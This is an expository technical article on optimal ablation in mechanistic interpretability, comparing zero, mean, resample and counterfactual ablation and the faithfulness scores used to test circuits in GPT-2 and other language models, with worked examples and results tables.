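# Optimal Ablation and Circuit Faithfulness

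## Circuits, ablation and faithfulness scores

Optimal ablation is a technique for testing explanations of how a neural network works. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that studies a trained network's internal computations to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers in this field often explain a behaviour by proposing that a small subset of the network's components, called a circuit, produces it. To test the proposal, they ablate (switch off) all the other components and check whether the circuit still behaves like the whole network. Later components still need an input, so ablating a component means replacing its output with a substitute, called the replacement value.

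A badly chosen replacement value can ruin a network's computation even when the component it replaces did nothing useful. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes using gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network's weights, to find the constants that make the ablated network match the full one as closely as possible. Circuits tested with these constants match the full network more closely than they do with older replacement values, as expected, since the constants are trained for that match. It is still unclear whether the higher scores are also more accurate. The older values may have caused damage of their own that the trained constants avoid, or the trained constants may perform part of the computation attributed to the circuit.

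### The model as a graph

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards and unusually well understood by interpretability researchers. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other positions to this vector, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) add the results of processing each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. The last step converts the final vector into logits, one number for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

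No component overwrites the residual stream. Each one only adds to it:

stream after layer ℓ = token embedding + all head outputs up to layer ℓ + all MLP outputs up to layer ℓ

The input to a head in layer 7, for example, is a plain sum of everything that earlier components produced, so a researcher can treat each term as a separate connection and change it without changing the others. This gives a computational graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output. Each edge carries one node's output into one particular later node.

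In Li and Janson's version of the graph, each head has three edges from every earlier node, one each for its query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it takes from them. GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges between heads, 3,744 between a head and either an MLP block or the input, 78 among the MLP blocks and the input, and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491.

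Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what a single later node receives, so it is the finer instrument. To keep a circuit and ablate the rest, the researcher runs the model on an ordinary prompt and computes the input to each node v as

input to v = Σ [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · aᵤ ]

where the sum runs over the edges e into v, u is the node at the start of each edge, iₑ is 1 if the circuit contains the edge and 0 if not, zᵤ is u's output and aᵤ is its replacement value. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give this formula for the case where aᵤ comes from running the model on a second prompt, and they add a detail that is easy to miss. The output zᵤ is whatever u produces during the ablated run. It need not equal u's output in the intact model, because u's own inputs may already contain replacement values.

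A retained component keeps its weights but not its usual inputs. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges. With a circuit that small, at least 98% of the model's edges carry replacement values, and most of what a retained head receives may come from them. The choice of replacement values therefore probably makes a difference.

### The two tasks

Every circuit is specific to a task, meaning a family of prompts on which the model does something recognisable. Two tasks recur throughout this literature.

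*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A few other heads in the circuit lower the logit of the right answer.

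The second task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which any two digits above 32 are a valid ending. The measure is the total probability on valid endings minus the total on invalid ones. GPT-2 small averages 81.7%, and the circuit found by hand still reached 72.7% with most of the model ablated.

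### Two ways of keeping score

A logit difference involves only two tokens. To compare whole predictions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution Q stands in for another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum over all possible next tokens y. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise, and it grows quickly when Q puts very little probability on something that P considers likely. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). A circuit that reverses the model's preference, with 0.1 and 0.9, has a divergence of about 1.76.

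Li and Janson's main quantity, the ablation loss gap Δ, rests on this. It is the loss of the ablated model minus the loss of the full model, averaged over the task's prompts, where "loss" means distance from the full model's own predictions. The full model is at distance zero from itself, so with KL divergence the gap reduces to

Δ = average over prompts x of D( M(x) ‖ M_C(x) )

where M(x) is the full model's prediction and M_C(x) is the prediction with only the circuit C intact. Lower is better, and nothing can score below zero.

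Li and Janson measure a circuit's distance from the model rather than from the right answer mainly because a model may perform worse on one task as a trade-off for performing better on others. A circuit that left out the components responsible for this trade-off could outperform the model on that task, which would make it a poor description of the model. Comparing against the model is also more useful in practice, because a full predicted distribution carries far more information per prompt than a single correct token.

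The other common score is normalised faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m is a task measure such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, that is, the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it reaches the full model's level. The formula remains in use, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

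The IOI numbers can serve for a worked case. The full model's mean logit difference is 3.56, and Wang and colleagues' circuit fell short of it by 0.46, which puts it at 3.10. They did not subtract an empty-circuit baseline, so suppose for illustration that the empty circuit scores 0.56. Then

f = (3.10 − 0.56) / (3.56 − 0.56) = 2.54 / 3.00 ≈ 0.85

Suppose a different circuit, one without the heads that lower the right answer's logit, has a logit difference of 4.16. Its score is 3.60 / 3.00 = 1.2. It recovers 120% of the model's performance because it is better at the task than the model is, so it is not a faithful copy. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports IOI circuits with f = 1.167 and f = 1.486 when the replacement values are averages over other prompts. With trained constants, the same circuits scored 0.869 and 0.971. Training the constants to minimise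 KL divergence therefore need not raise f, since a circuit that overshoots the model also diverges from it.

The baseline m(∅) is also somewhat suspect, because the result of ablating everything depends on the replacement rule. If another rule gave an m(∅) of −1.44 and left m(C) at 3.10, f would rise from 0.85 to 4.54 / 5.00, or about 0.91. In practice m(C) also changes with the rule, which makes values of f under two rules even harder to compare.

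Averaging can also hide errors that cancel across prompts. If a circuit's logit difference is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half, the mean is exactly right and f equals 1. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reported that the hand-found IOI circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual prompts. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel. Close agreement on one prompt is still weak evidence of faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that two very different functions can coincide at a single point.

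Mueller and colleagues distinguish two aims that "faithfulness" covers. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, in which case a higher f is better. The other is to find all the components that affect the model's behaviour, including those that hurt performance. The target is then f = 1, and a score above 1 counts as an error just as a score below 1 does. Li and Janson's Δ belongs with this second aim.

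### Scores as search targets

Researchers use these scores to find circuits as well as to grade finished ones, which makes any flaw in the scores more serious. Nobody can test every subset of 32,491 edges, so automated methods search for a small subset that scores well. Three approaches dominate.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. On the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

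Edge attribution patching takes much less compute because it estimates every edge's effect at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's value by the gradient of the loss, then keeps the k edges with the largest estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that the basic version fails with KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing is ablated and every gradient there is zero. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, avoids this by averaging gradients at several points between the original prompt and an altered one.

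Learned masks give each component or edge a coefficient between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept). Gradient descent adjusts all the coefficients together to keep the KL divergence low and the circuit small. A final step rounds each coefficient to 0 or 1.

Which method works best is unsettled. Mueller and colleagues found EAP-IG strongest on average across their benchmark. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues for ACDC because ranking edges independently can leave disconnected pieces. In its tests on models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The two results may be compatible, since the first is based on faithfulness over many circuit sizes and the second on accuracy at a matched size.

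All three methods share the faults of the score they use. If a replacement value disrupts later heads, ablating the edge raises the divergence even if the edge carried nothing relevant, so the search keeps it. If the replacement value happens to help, the search drops the edge, and the circuit looks smaller and better than it should.

Miller and colleagues showed that the circuit depends on the ablation method, using a toy transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information it uses from one of the edges into a head is token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so the edge has to be included.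 Conmy and colleagues had searched for the circuit using values from other prompts but scored the results against the circuit defined by zeros, and their methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for searching and scoring, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

A search can also seem to find a circuit in a network that lacks the ability being studied. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running their methods on "reset" networks, which served as controls. The divergences were clearly worse than on the trained network, as they should be, but the learned-mask method still fit the controls to some degree, most easily with zeros as replacement values. They took this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist. Optimal ablation lets such a search adjust the replacement values too.

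## Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation

The ablation methods used before optimal ablation differ in how they choose aᵤ, the replacement value for component u. This choice determines how much the ablated part of the model can still contribute and how the ablation distorts the remaining computation. In the formulas below, zᵤ(x) is u's output when the intact model runs on prompt x.

### Constant values

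Zero ablation uses

aᵤ = 0

and so removes everything u contributed, including anything it contributed identically on every prompt. Its weakness is that zero is an arbitrary point for most networks. Suppose someone adds a fixed vector c to every output of a head and subtracts c from the constant term (the bias) that the same layer adds to the residual stream. The two changes cancel, and the model predicts exactly what it did before. Zero-ablating the head now leaves the stream short by c, though, so two models that compute the same function get different scores. Under mean ablation they get the same score, because the head's mean shifts by c as well.

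Mean ablation uses

aᵤ = average of zᵤ(x′) over the prompts x′ in a reference set D

often with a separate average for each token position. Anything that u outputs on every prompt in D survives, and anything that varies across D averages out. The choice of D therefore matters a great deal. Every IOI prompt stops where a name should come next. If D contains only such prompts, a head that raises the logits of all names keeps that effect even after ablation, and a circuit can do without it. If D is a broad sample of text, the effect mostly disappears and the circuit has to include the head. Miller and colleagues treat this as a choice about which task the circuit should explain.

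A mean may also match nothing that the component ever outputs. A head that adds the vector v on half the prompts and −v on the other half has a mean of zero, which it never produces. More generally, for any output z,

‖average of z‖² = average of ‖z‖² − total variance of z

so the mean is shorter than a typical output, and the shortfall grows with how much the output varies. When most of the model sits at its mean, the residual stream is shorter than usual too. Transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each component reads it, and this rescaling then magnifies whatever the circuit itself contributes.

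*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed another constant, the modal value. Its "peak ablation" sorts the values of each neuron (here, a single number inside a head's output) into a histogram and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that neurons stay at a default value unless relevant features are present. With half the attention neurons ablated at random in OPT 1.3B, a language model from Meta, next-token accuracy fell from 55.1% to 44.5% with peaks, 42.4% with means and 41.8% with zeros. With 90% ablated in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, the order reversed, with accuracy at 6.4% for peaks, 10.5% for means and 11.2% for zeros. Like mean ablation, peak ablation can also produce a combination of values that never occurs, because it chooses the value for each neuron separately.

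### Values from other runs

Resample ablation uses

aᵤ = zᵤ(x′), for a prompt x′ picked at random from D

Every replacement is now a value the component actually outputs, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. If x′ is about Scott and Jeremy, an ablated head may supply "Scott" to a computation about John and Mary. This can shift the prediction towards a specific wrong answer, whereas a mean would only have weakened the prediction of the right one.

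Prompts with different wording cause a further problem, because the replacement at position 10 comes from position 10 of the other prompt, whatever token is there. The table lines up three IOI prompts from Miller and colleagues, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token.

| Position | Current prompt | Prompt from another template | Names-only counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When | Then | When |
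| 2 | John | , | Gary |
| 3 | and | Scott | and |
| 4 | Mary | and | Nora |
| 5 | went | Jeremy | went |
| 6 | to | went | to |
| 7 | the | to | the |
| 8 | store | the | store |
| 9 | , | hospital | , |
| 10 | John | . | Naomi |
| 11 | bought | Jeremy | bought |
| 12 | flowers | gave | flowers |
| 13 | for | a | for |
| 14 | | snack | |
| 15 | | to | |

The task depends on the repeated "John" at position 10, where resampling from the other template supplies values computed at a full stop. At position 13, where the model makes its prediction, the replacements come from the "a" in "gave a snack", which should be followed by a thing, not a person. A circuit could therefore score badly even if it handled the names perfectly.

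Counterfactual ablation avoids the misalignment by pairing each prompt with a twin:

aᵤ = zᵤ(x̃), where x̃ is x with a few chosen words changed

In the last column, only three of the thirteen tokens differ from x, and every token keeps its grammatical role. No name occurs twice, so the twin has no correct answer to carry over. But the other ten tokens are unchanged, so a component that encodes the shop, or the fact that a name comes next, still passes on that information when nominally ablated. The ablation therefore tests only information about the names.

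An ablation is "total" if its replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero ablation is total, and so are mean and resample ablation if the researcher uses the same D for every prompt. Counterfactual ablation is not total, and in practice mean ablation sometimes isn't either. For example, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts that shared the current prompt's template, which keeps the positions aligned but lets the replacement value depend on the template.

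Gaussian-noise ablation is not total either. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens of x, runs the model on the result and takes the replacement values from that run. Because the noise is added to x rather than replacing it, some information about x may remain. Adding more noise removes more of this information but also moves the input further from ordinary inputs. Miller and colleagues note that this method, like zero ablation, can push the model's activations well outside their usual range.

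### Objections to mean ablation, and a reply

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a detailed case for resampling. Its *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation of a model by resampling the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right, and checking that the model's behaviour persists. The appendix raises three objections to using zeros or means instead.

Zero and mean ablation can both take the model off-distribution, into internal states that it does not reach on ordinary inputs. Training did not constrain the model's behavior in these states, so the ablated model may perform worse or better than it should.

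Whether ablation overstates or understates a module's importance can also depend on the data. For example, a model that predicts numbers might contain a module with no useful role on the data in question, but setting that module to its mean might raise the model's predictions by 2. Ablation would then look harmful on examples where the model guesses too high. On examples where it guesses 2 too low, ablation would remove the error and look like an improvement.

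The last objection is that constants remove variation the model may depend on. The appendix describes a model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The model normally uses M1 and M2. If dropout removes M2, the model uses M3 in its place and does almost as well. Setting M2 to zero (also its mean in this example) has the same effect, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 gives the model plausible but wrong values, and the resulting drop in performance shows that M2 matters.

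The first objection still partly applies to resampling. Each replacement value is realistic on its own, but the circuit's outputs are based on one prompt and the replacements on another, and no ordinary input produces that combination.

Three years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI defended mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as about 1 in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to read. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 when every other node was frozen at its mean activation over the training data.

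They accept that these circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that any irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on training data without harming performance. In early tests, this standard was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that the loss of rigour is modest. Off-distribution values matter only if the circuit depends on nodes that the researchers called irrelevant, and even then unusual values should harm performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects should likewise make circuits look worse on average, so the scores are unlikely to be too high. To guard against lost variation, they also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, which severely impaired performance.

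Gao and colleagues also preferred means to counterfactual twins because values from a twin can lead the search to miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable began as a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching in values from the twin leaves information about the name available throughout the model, and the search omits the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final position. A mean over the training data removes that information, so the circuit has to include the part that copies it. In their early experiments, patching in values from twins made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

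This is a good argument against twins. It is a much weaker argument for means over resampling from the training data, since resampling would also remove the variable name. The reverse test is also weaker than it looks. In the three-module example, the wrong circuit of M1 and M3 passes both tests. It performs well with M2 at its mean, and ablating the circuit ruins performance because the model needs M1.

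The claim that unusual values rarely help may well hold for a circuit picked in advance, but an automated search tries a huge number of subsets and keeps one that scores well, so rare lucky combinations can be enough. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found signs of this when he replicated the method on two-layer models trained on short stories. He made a pronoun task nonsensical by changing the correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," to "when", and the correct continuation after a male name to "is". The search still found a circuit with a loss under 0.05, which means more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the genuine pronoun task.

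Drori used zero ablation for these tests, so they are only indirect evidence about mean ablation. He had switched from mean to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly every comparison. He later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. A commenter on his post reported that in the original experiments, zero ablation had generally given larger circuits than mean ablation. Drori also observed the rescaling effect. The residual stream was smaller in the ablated models, so the last rescaling step magnified it more than usual. When he froze the scaling factors at their values in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

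### How far published scores move

Miller and colleagues measured how much these decisions matter for circuits that other researchers had published. They list six choices in an ablation test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate at every token position. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly study the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. They measure the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, without subtracting a baseline for the empty circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% when they ablated whole nodes at specific token positions, using means over ABC prompts, which contain three different names, like the names-only counterfactual above. Miller and colleagues then varied this procedure.

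| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher; median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower; statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Consistently lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Rises steadily |
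| Test only prompts that name the right answer second | Higher than for prompts that name it first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Node ablation keeps every connection between two retained heads, including those outside the published circuit. Edge ablation at the specified positions removes these outside connections too, so it is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed. It is therefore awkward that this version overshoots the full model by so much. If they had tested the circuit this way, they might have trusted it less or included different edges.

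An average over n prompts equals the true mean plus an error whose variance is 1/n of the variance for a single prompt. At n = 1, mean ablation is the same as resampling. The steady rise in scores with n and the lower scores under resampling are therefore probably one effect, because averaging over more replacement prompts reduces interference from the particular names in them. Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts per template, so their "mean" still contained some of this interference.

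The last row of the table involves no change to the model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate recovery for each prompt separately, the circuit recovers 200% and 80%, for an average of 140%. Prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average of these percentages, and some individual prompts came out at tens of thousands of percent.

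The scores of two other circuits also depended on the ablation method. The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, completes the argument names in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered it, tested it by resampling whole nodes at all token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave much better scores than resampling, so the same circuit could have looked better or worse than its discoverers believed. Ablating at only the specified positions gave low scores for both nodes and edges. Miller and colleagues infer that the circuit performs significant computation at positions missing from its published description.

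The Sports Players circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Using values from other prompts instead gave 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit. Each replacement prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values pushed the model towards a wrong answer every time. The information that replacement values add can therefore lower a score all the way to 0%. This result does not refute the circuit's discoverers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a complete circuit.

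Miller and colleagues recommend matching the ablation to how the circuit is defined, using edge ablation for a circuit defined by edges and position-specific ablation for one defined at particular positions. They see no generally correct choice between mean and resample ablation.

### Robustness checks from 2026

More recent studies often run their main experiments under one ablation rule and repeat them under another. Li and Subramani (2026) did this on the largest scale in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, with six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested whether a task's circuit is consistent (the same components recur from prompt to prompt) and specific (ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does). Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of circuits made of individual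 MLP neurons.

Their main experiments zero-ablate the circuit. An appendix repeats them with mean ablation, using means taken at each token position over altered versions of the task's prompts. The table gives results for circuits chosen by EAP-IG and by a related method, RelP. "Necessity" is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The "specificity gap" is the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses when its own circuit is ablated.

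| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions hold under both zero and mean ablation. At these settings, the accuracy drops under the two rules had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. A few results shifted more than average. In the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.48 and 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 with mean ablation.

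This is reassuring for experiments of the same kind, but Li and Subramani ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks typically had tens of components, out of at least 234 in the model, so most of the network still ran on its normal values. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and ablates the rest, which is nearly the whole model, so results could differ far more between rules. Single findings can change even when researchers ablate very little. In the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, switching between the two rules changed which head appeared to drive one learned feature, in one layer of one model.

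In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test under both rules. They looked for the attention heads that two Llama 3.2 models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and tested those heads on four other languages of Indonesia. The circuits had about 63 of 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 53 of 672 in the 3-billion-parameter one. They compared these circuits with equally large sets of heads from outside the circuit, including a random set and a set of heads with near-zero estimated relevance to the task. In the table, faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the chosen heads are active, and knockout is the percentage lost when only those heads are ablated. All figures are averages over the five languages.

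| Model and heads | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, zero | Knockout, mean | Knockout, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, circuit | 89.1 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| 1B, near-zero relevance | 61.1 | 43.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1B, random | 62.0 | 54.6 | 13.9 | 19.3 |
| 3B, circuit | 90.9 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| 3B, near-zero relevance | 62.1 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 3B, random | 62.2 | 52.0 | 3.1 | −1.8 |

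The circuit ranks first in every column on knockout, but on faithfulness it ranks first only under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the smaller model's circuit scores barely higher on faithfulness than a random set of heads, and the larger model's circuit scores lower than heads that seem to have almost nothing to do with the task. Nur'aini and colleagues conclude that knockout is the more informative test under zero ablation, since a set of heads can score well on faithfulness because the model is redundant or because the ablation removed other heads that were interfering.

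The circuit's clear lead under mean ablation partly reflects how they chose it. After ranking the heads, they pruned the circuit to maximise a weighted sum of faithfulness and knockout, both measured with mean ablation, so that was the ablation method most likely to favour it. Random guessing can also produce a high faithfulness percentage, because it is right a third of the time when there are three possible labels. If the full model's accuracy in some language were only 40%, a set of heads that contributed nothing would still score about 83%.

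## How optimal ablation is defined and computed

Zero, mean and resample ablation each set a component's replacement value by a fixed rule, regardless of how that value affects the rest of the model. Li and Janson start by asking what the best performance on the task is that the model could have achieved without the component. They turn each part of this question into a condition on the ablation.

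"Performance" means closeness to the full model's own predictions, which the loss gap Δ measures. "The model could have achieved" means that only the component's output may change while all the weights stay fixed, which rules out retraining. Training with dropout could teach a network to treat a zero as a missing component, but that would be a different network, and probably a more redundant one, because its components would learn to compensate for missing ones.

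"Without the component" means that the ablation must be total, so that the replacement value carries no information about the current prompt. If M(x; a) is the model's prediction on prompt x when the value a replaces the component's output, a total ablation predicts with

M(x; R), where R is statistically independent of x

R can be random or constant. The condition applies only to the component under test. Other components still process x and may carry some of the same information.

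"Best" selects one method from all of these. Suppose that two total ablations of the same head raise the loss by 0.1 and 0.5. Both remove everything the head's output revealed about the prompt, so the missing information cannot account for more than 0.1. The other 0.4 must come from the particular values that the second method put in. (Li and Janson call these two sources of loss deletion and spoofing.) They therefore use the value with the lowest average loss:

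g(a) = average over prompts x of D( M(x) ‖ M(x; a) )

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

The loss gap is Δ_opt = g(a*). a* is the same for every prompt in the task, and it is a vector if the component outputs a vector.

### Why no total ablation scores lower

A random replacement value might seem able to beat any single constant, since it can vary from run to run. Li and Janson prove that it cannot. By definition, the loss gap of a total ablation averages over both the prompts and the replacement values:

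Δ = average over x and R of D( M(x) ‖ M(x; R) )

Now consider only the runs in which R takes some particular value a. Because R is independent of x, these runs contain the same mix of prompts as the whole task, so their average loss is exactly g(a). Averaging over all the values that R can take gives

Δ = average over R of g(R)

Every g(R) in this average is at least g(a*), because a* minimises g. An average cannot fall below the smallest value that its terms can take, so

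Δ ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

The proof also works for a circuit, where the researcher ablates many components at once. The outputs of all the ablated components form one vector, and a* is the best constant value for that vector.

The theorem holds for the average over the task, so another method can do better on individual prompts. It also holds only for the loss that a* minimises, and only if the optimal constants have at least as much freedom as the values they are compared with. If mean ablation uses a separate mean at each token position and optimal ablation must use one constant for all positions, mean ablation could in principle have the lower loss. Where the theorem applies, it guarantees that optimal ablation has the lower loss, so that result is not evidence that a* was the right value to use, and the choice has to be justified by the argument for "best".

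The theorem doesn't cover counterfactual ablation because the replacement value comes from a twin of the current prompt and so depends on that prompt. The runs in which R equals a no longer contain the usual mix of prompts, so their average loss need not be g(a), and the proof fails. Counterfactual ablation can therefore score below Δ_opt. In the extreme case, the twin leaves the component's output unchanged and the loss gap is zero, even if the model depends heavily on the component. The proof fails for the same reason with Gaussian noise and with means over prompts that share the current prompt's template.

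### When the mean is already the best constant

Under certain conditions, mean ablation and optimal ablation coincide. Suppose that the loss is squared error, and that the model's output depends linearly on the component's output z:

M(x; a) = B(x)·a + b(x)

Here B(x) is a matrix and b(x) a vector, both of which can vary with the prompt, but B(x) has to be independent of z(x). Replacing z(x) with a changes the output by B(x)(a − z(x)), because b(x) cancels. With E for the average over prompts, the loss is

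E‖B(a − z)‖² = E[ (a − z)ᵀ S (a − z) ], where S = E[BᵀB]

Its gradient with respect to a is 2S(a − E[z]), which is zero when a is the mean of z.

Transformers meet none of these conditions. Attention, the MLP blocks and the rescaling of the residual stream are all nonlinear, and the usual loss is KL divergence. Independence matters even when everything else is linear. Suppose z is 0 on three quarters of prompts and 8 on the rest, and a later layer multiplies it by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. Something similar happens when an attention head attends more strongly to positions with a large signal. Errors on the second group then count 3² = 9 times as much, and the best constant is

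(¼ × 9 × 8) / (¾ × 1 + ¼ × 9) = 18 / 3 = 6

although the mean of z is 2. Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as an extension of the mean to nonlinear models. The mean is the constant closest to the component's outputs, and a* is the constant whose effect on the predictions is closest to theirs.

### A worked example

The same component has z = 0 on three quarters of prompts and z = 8 on the rest, but the model now answers "yes" with probability σ(z − 4), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The full model gives "yes" a probability of 0.018 when z is 0 and 0.982 when z is 8. Nothing else about the prompt affects the answer, so replacing z with a constant makes the probability of "yes" the same for every prompt. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

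| Replacement value | Probability of "yes" | Loss where z = 0 | Loss where z = 8 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.018 | 0 | 3.86 | 0.96 |
| Mean (2) | 0.119 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Resampled (0 or 8) | 0.018 or 0.982 | 0.96 | 2.89 | 1.45 |
| Optimal (about 2.95) | 0.259 | 0.23 | 1.24 | 0.48 |

To find the optimum, differentiate the average loss with respect to a. The result is

σ(a − 4) − p̄, where p̄ = ¾ × 0.018 + ¼ × 0.982 = 0.259

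so the best constant makes the ablated model predict the full model's average answer. Solving σ(a − 4) = 0.259 gives a ≈ 2.95, a value that the component never outputs. The mean does worse because σ is curved. Averaging z first and then applying σ gives a probability of 0.119, less than half the true average of 0.259.

As in the proof, the loss from resampling is a weighted average of the losses from constants. A constant 0 has an average loss of 0.96, and a constant 8 has an average loss of ¾ × 3.86 = 2.89. Resampling uses 0 three quarters of the time and 8 the rest, so its loss is ¾ × 0.96 + ¼ × 2.89 = 1.45. Most of this loss comes from confident wrong answers on individual runs. If we averaged the resampled predictions before comparing them with the full model, we would get 0.259 again, and a loss of 0.48. But Δ averages the losses, so every confident mistake counts in full. Zero ablation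 has no loss on the prompts where z is 0, but its average loss is still higher than the optimal constant's.

The remaining 0.48 comes from the information that the ablation removed. The full model gives nearly opposite answers in the two cases, and a constant cannot indicate which case applies. Even the best single prediction has to be a compromise. In terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty, the remaining loss is

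entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers = 0.572 − 0.090 = 0.482

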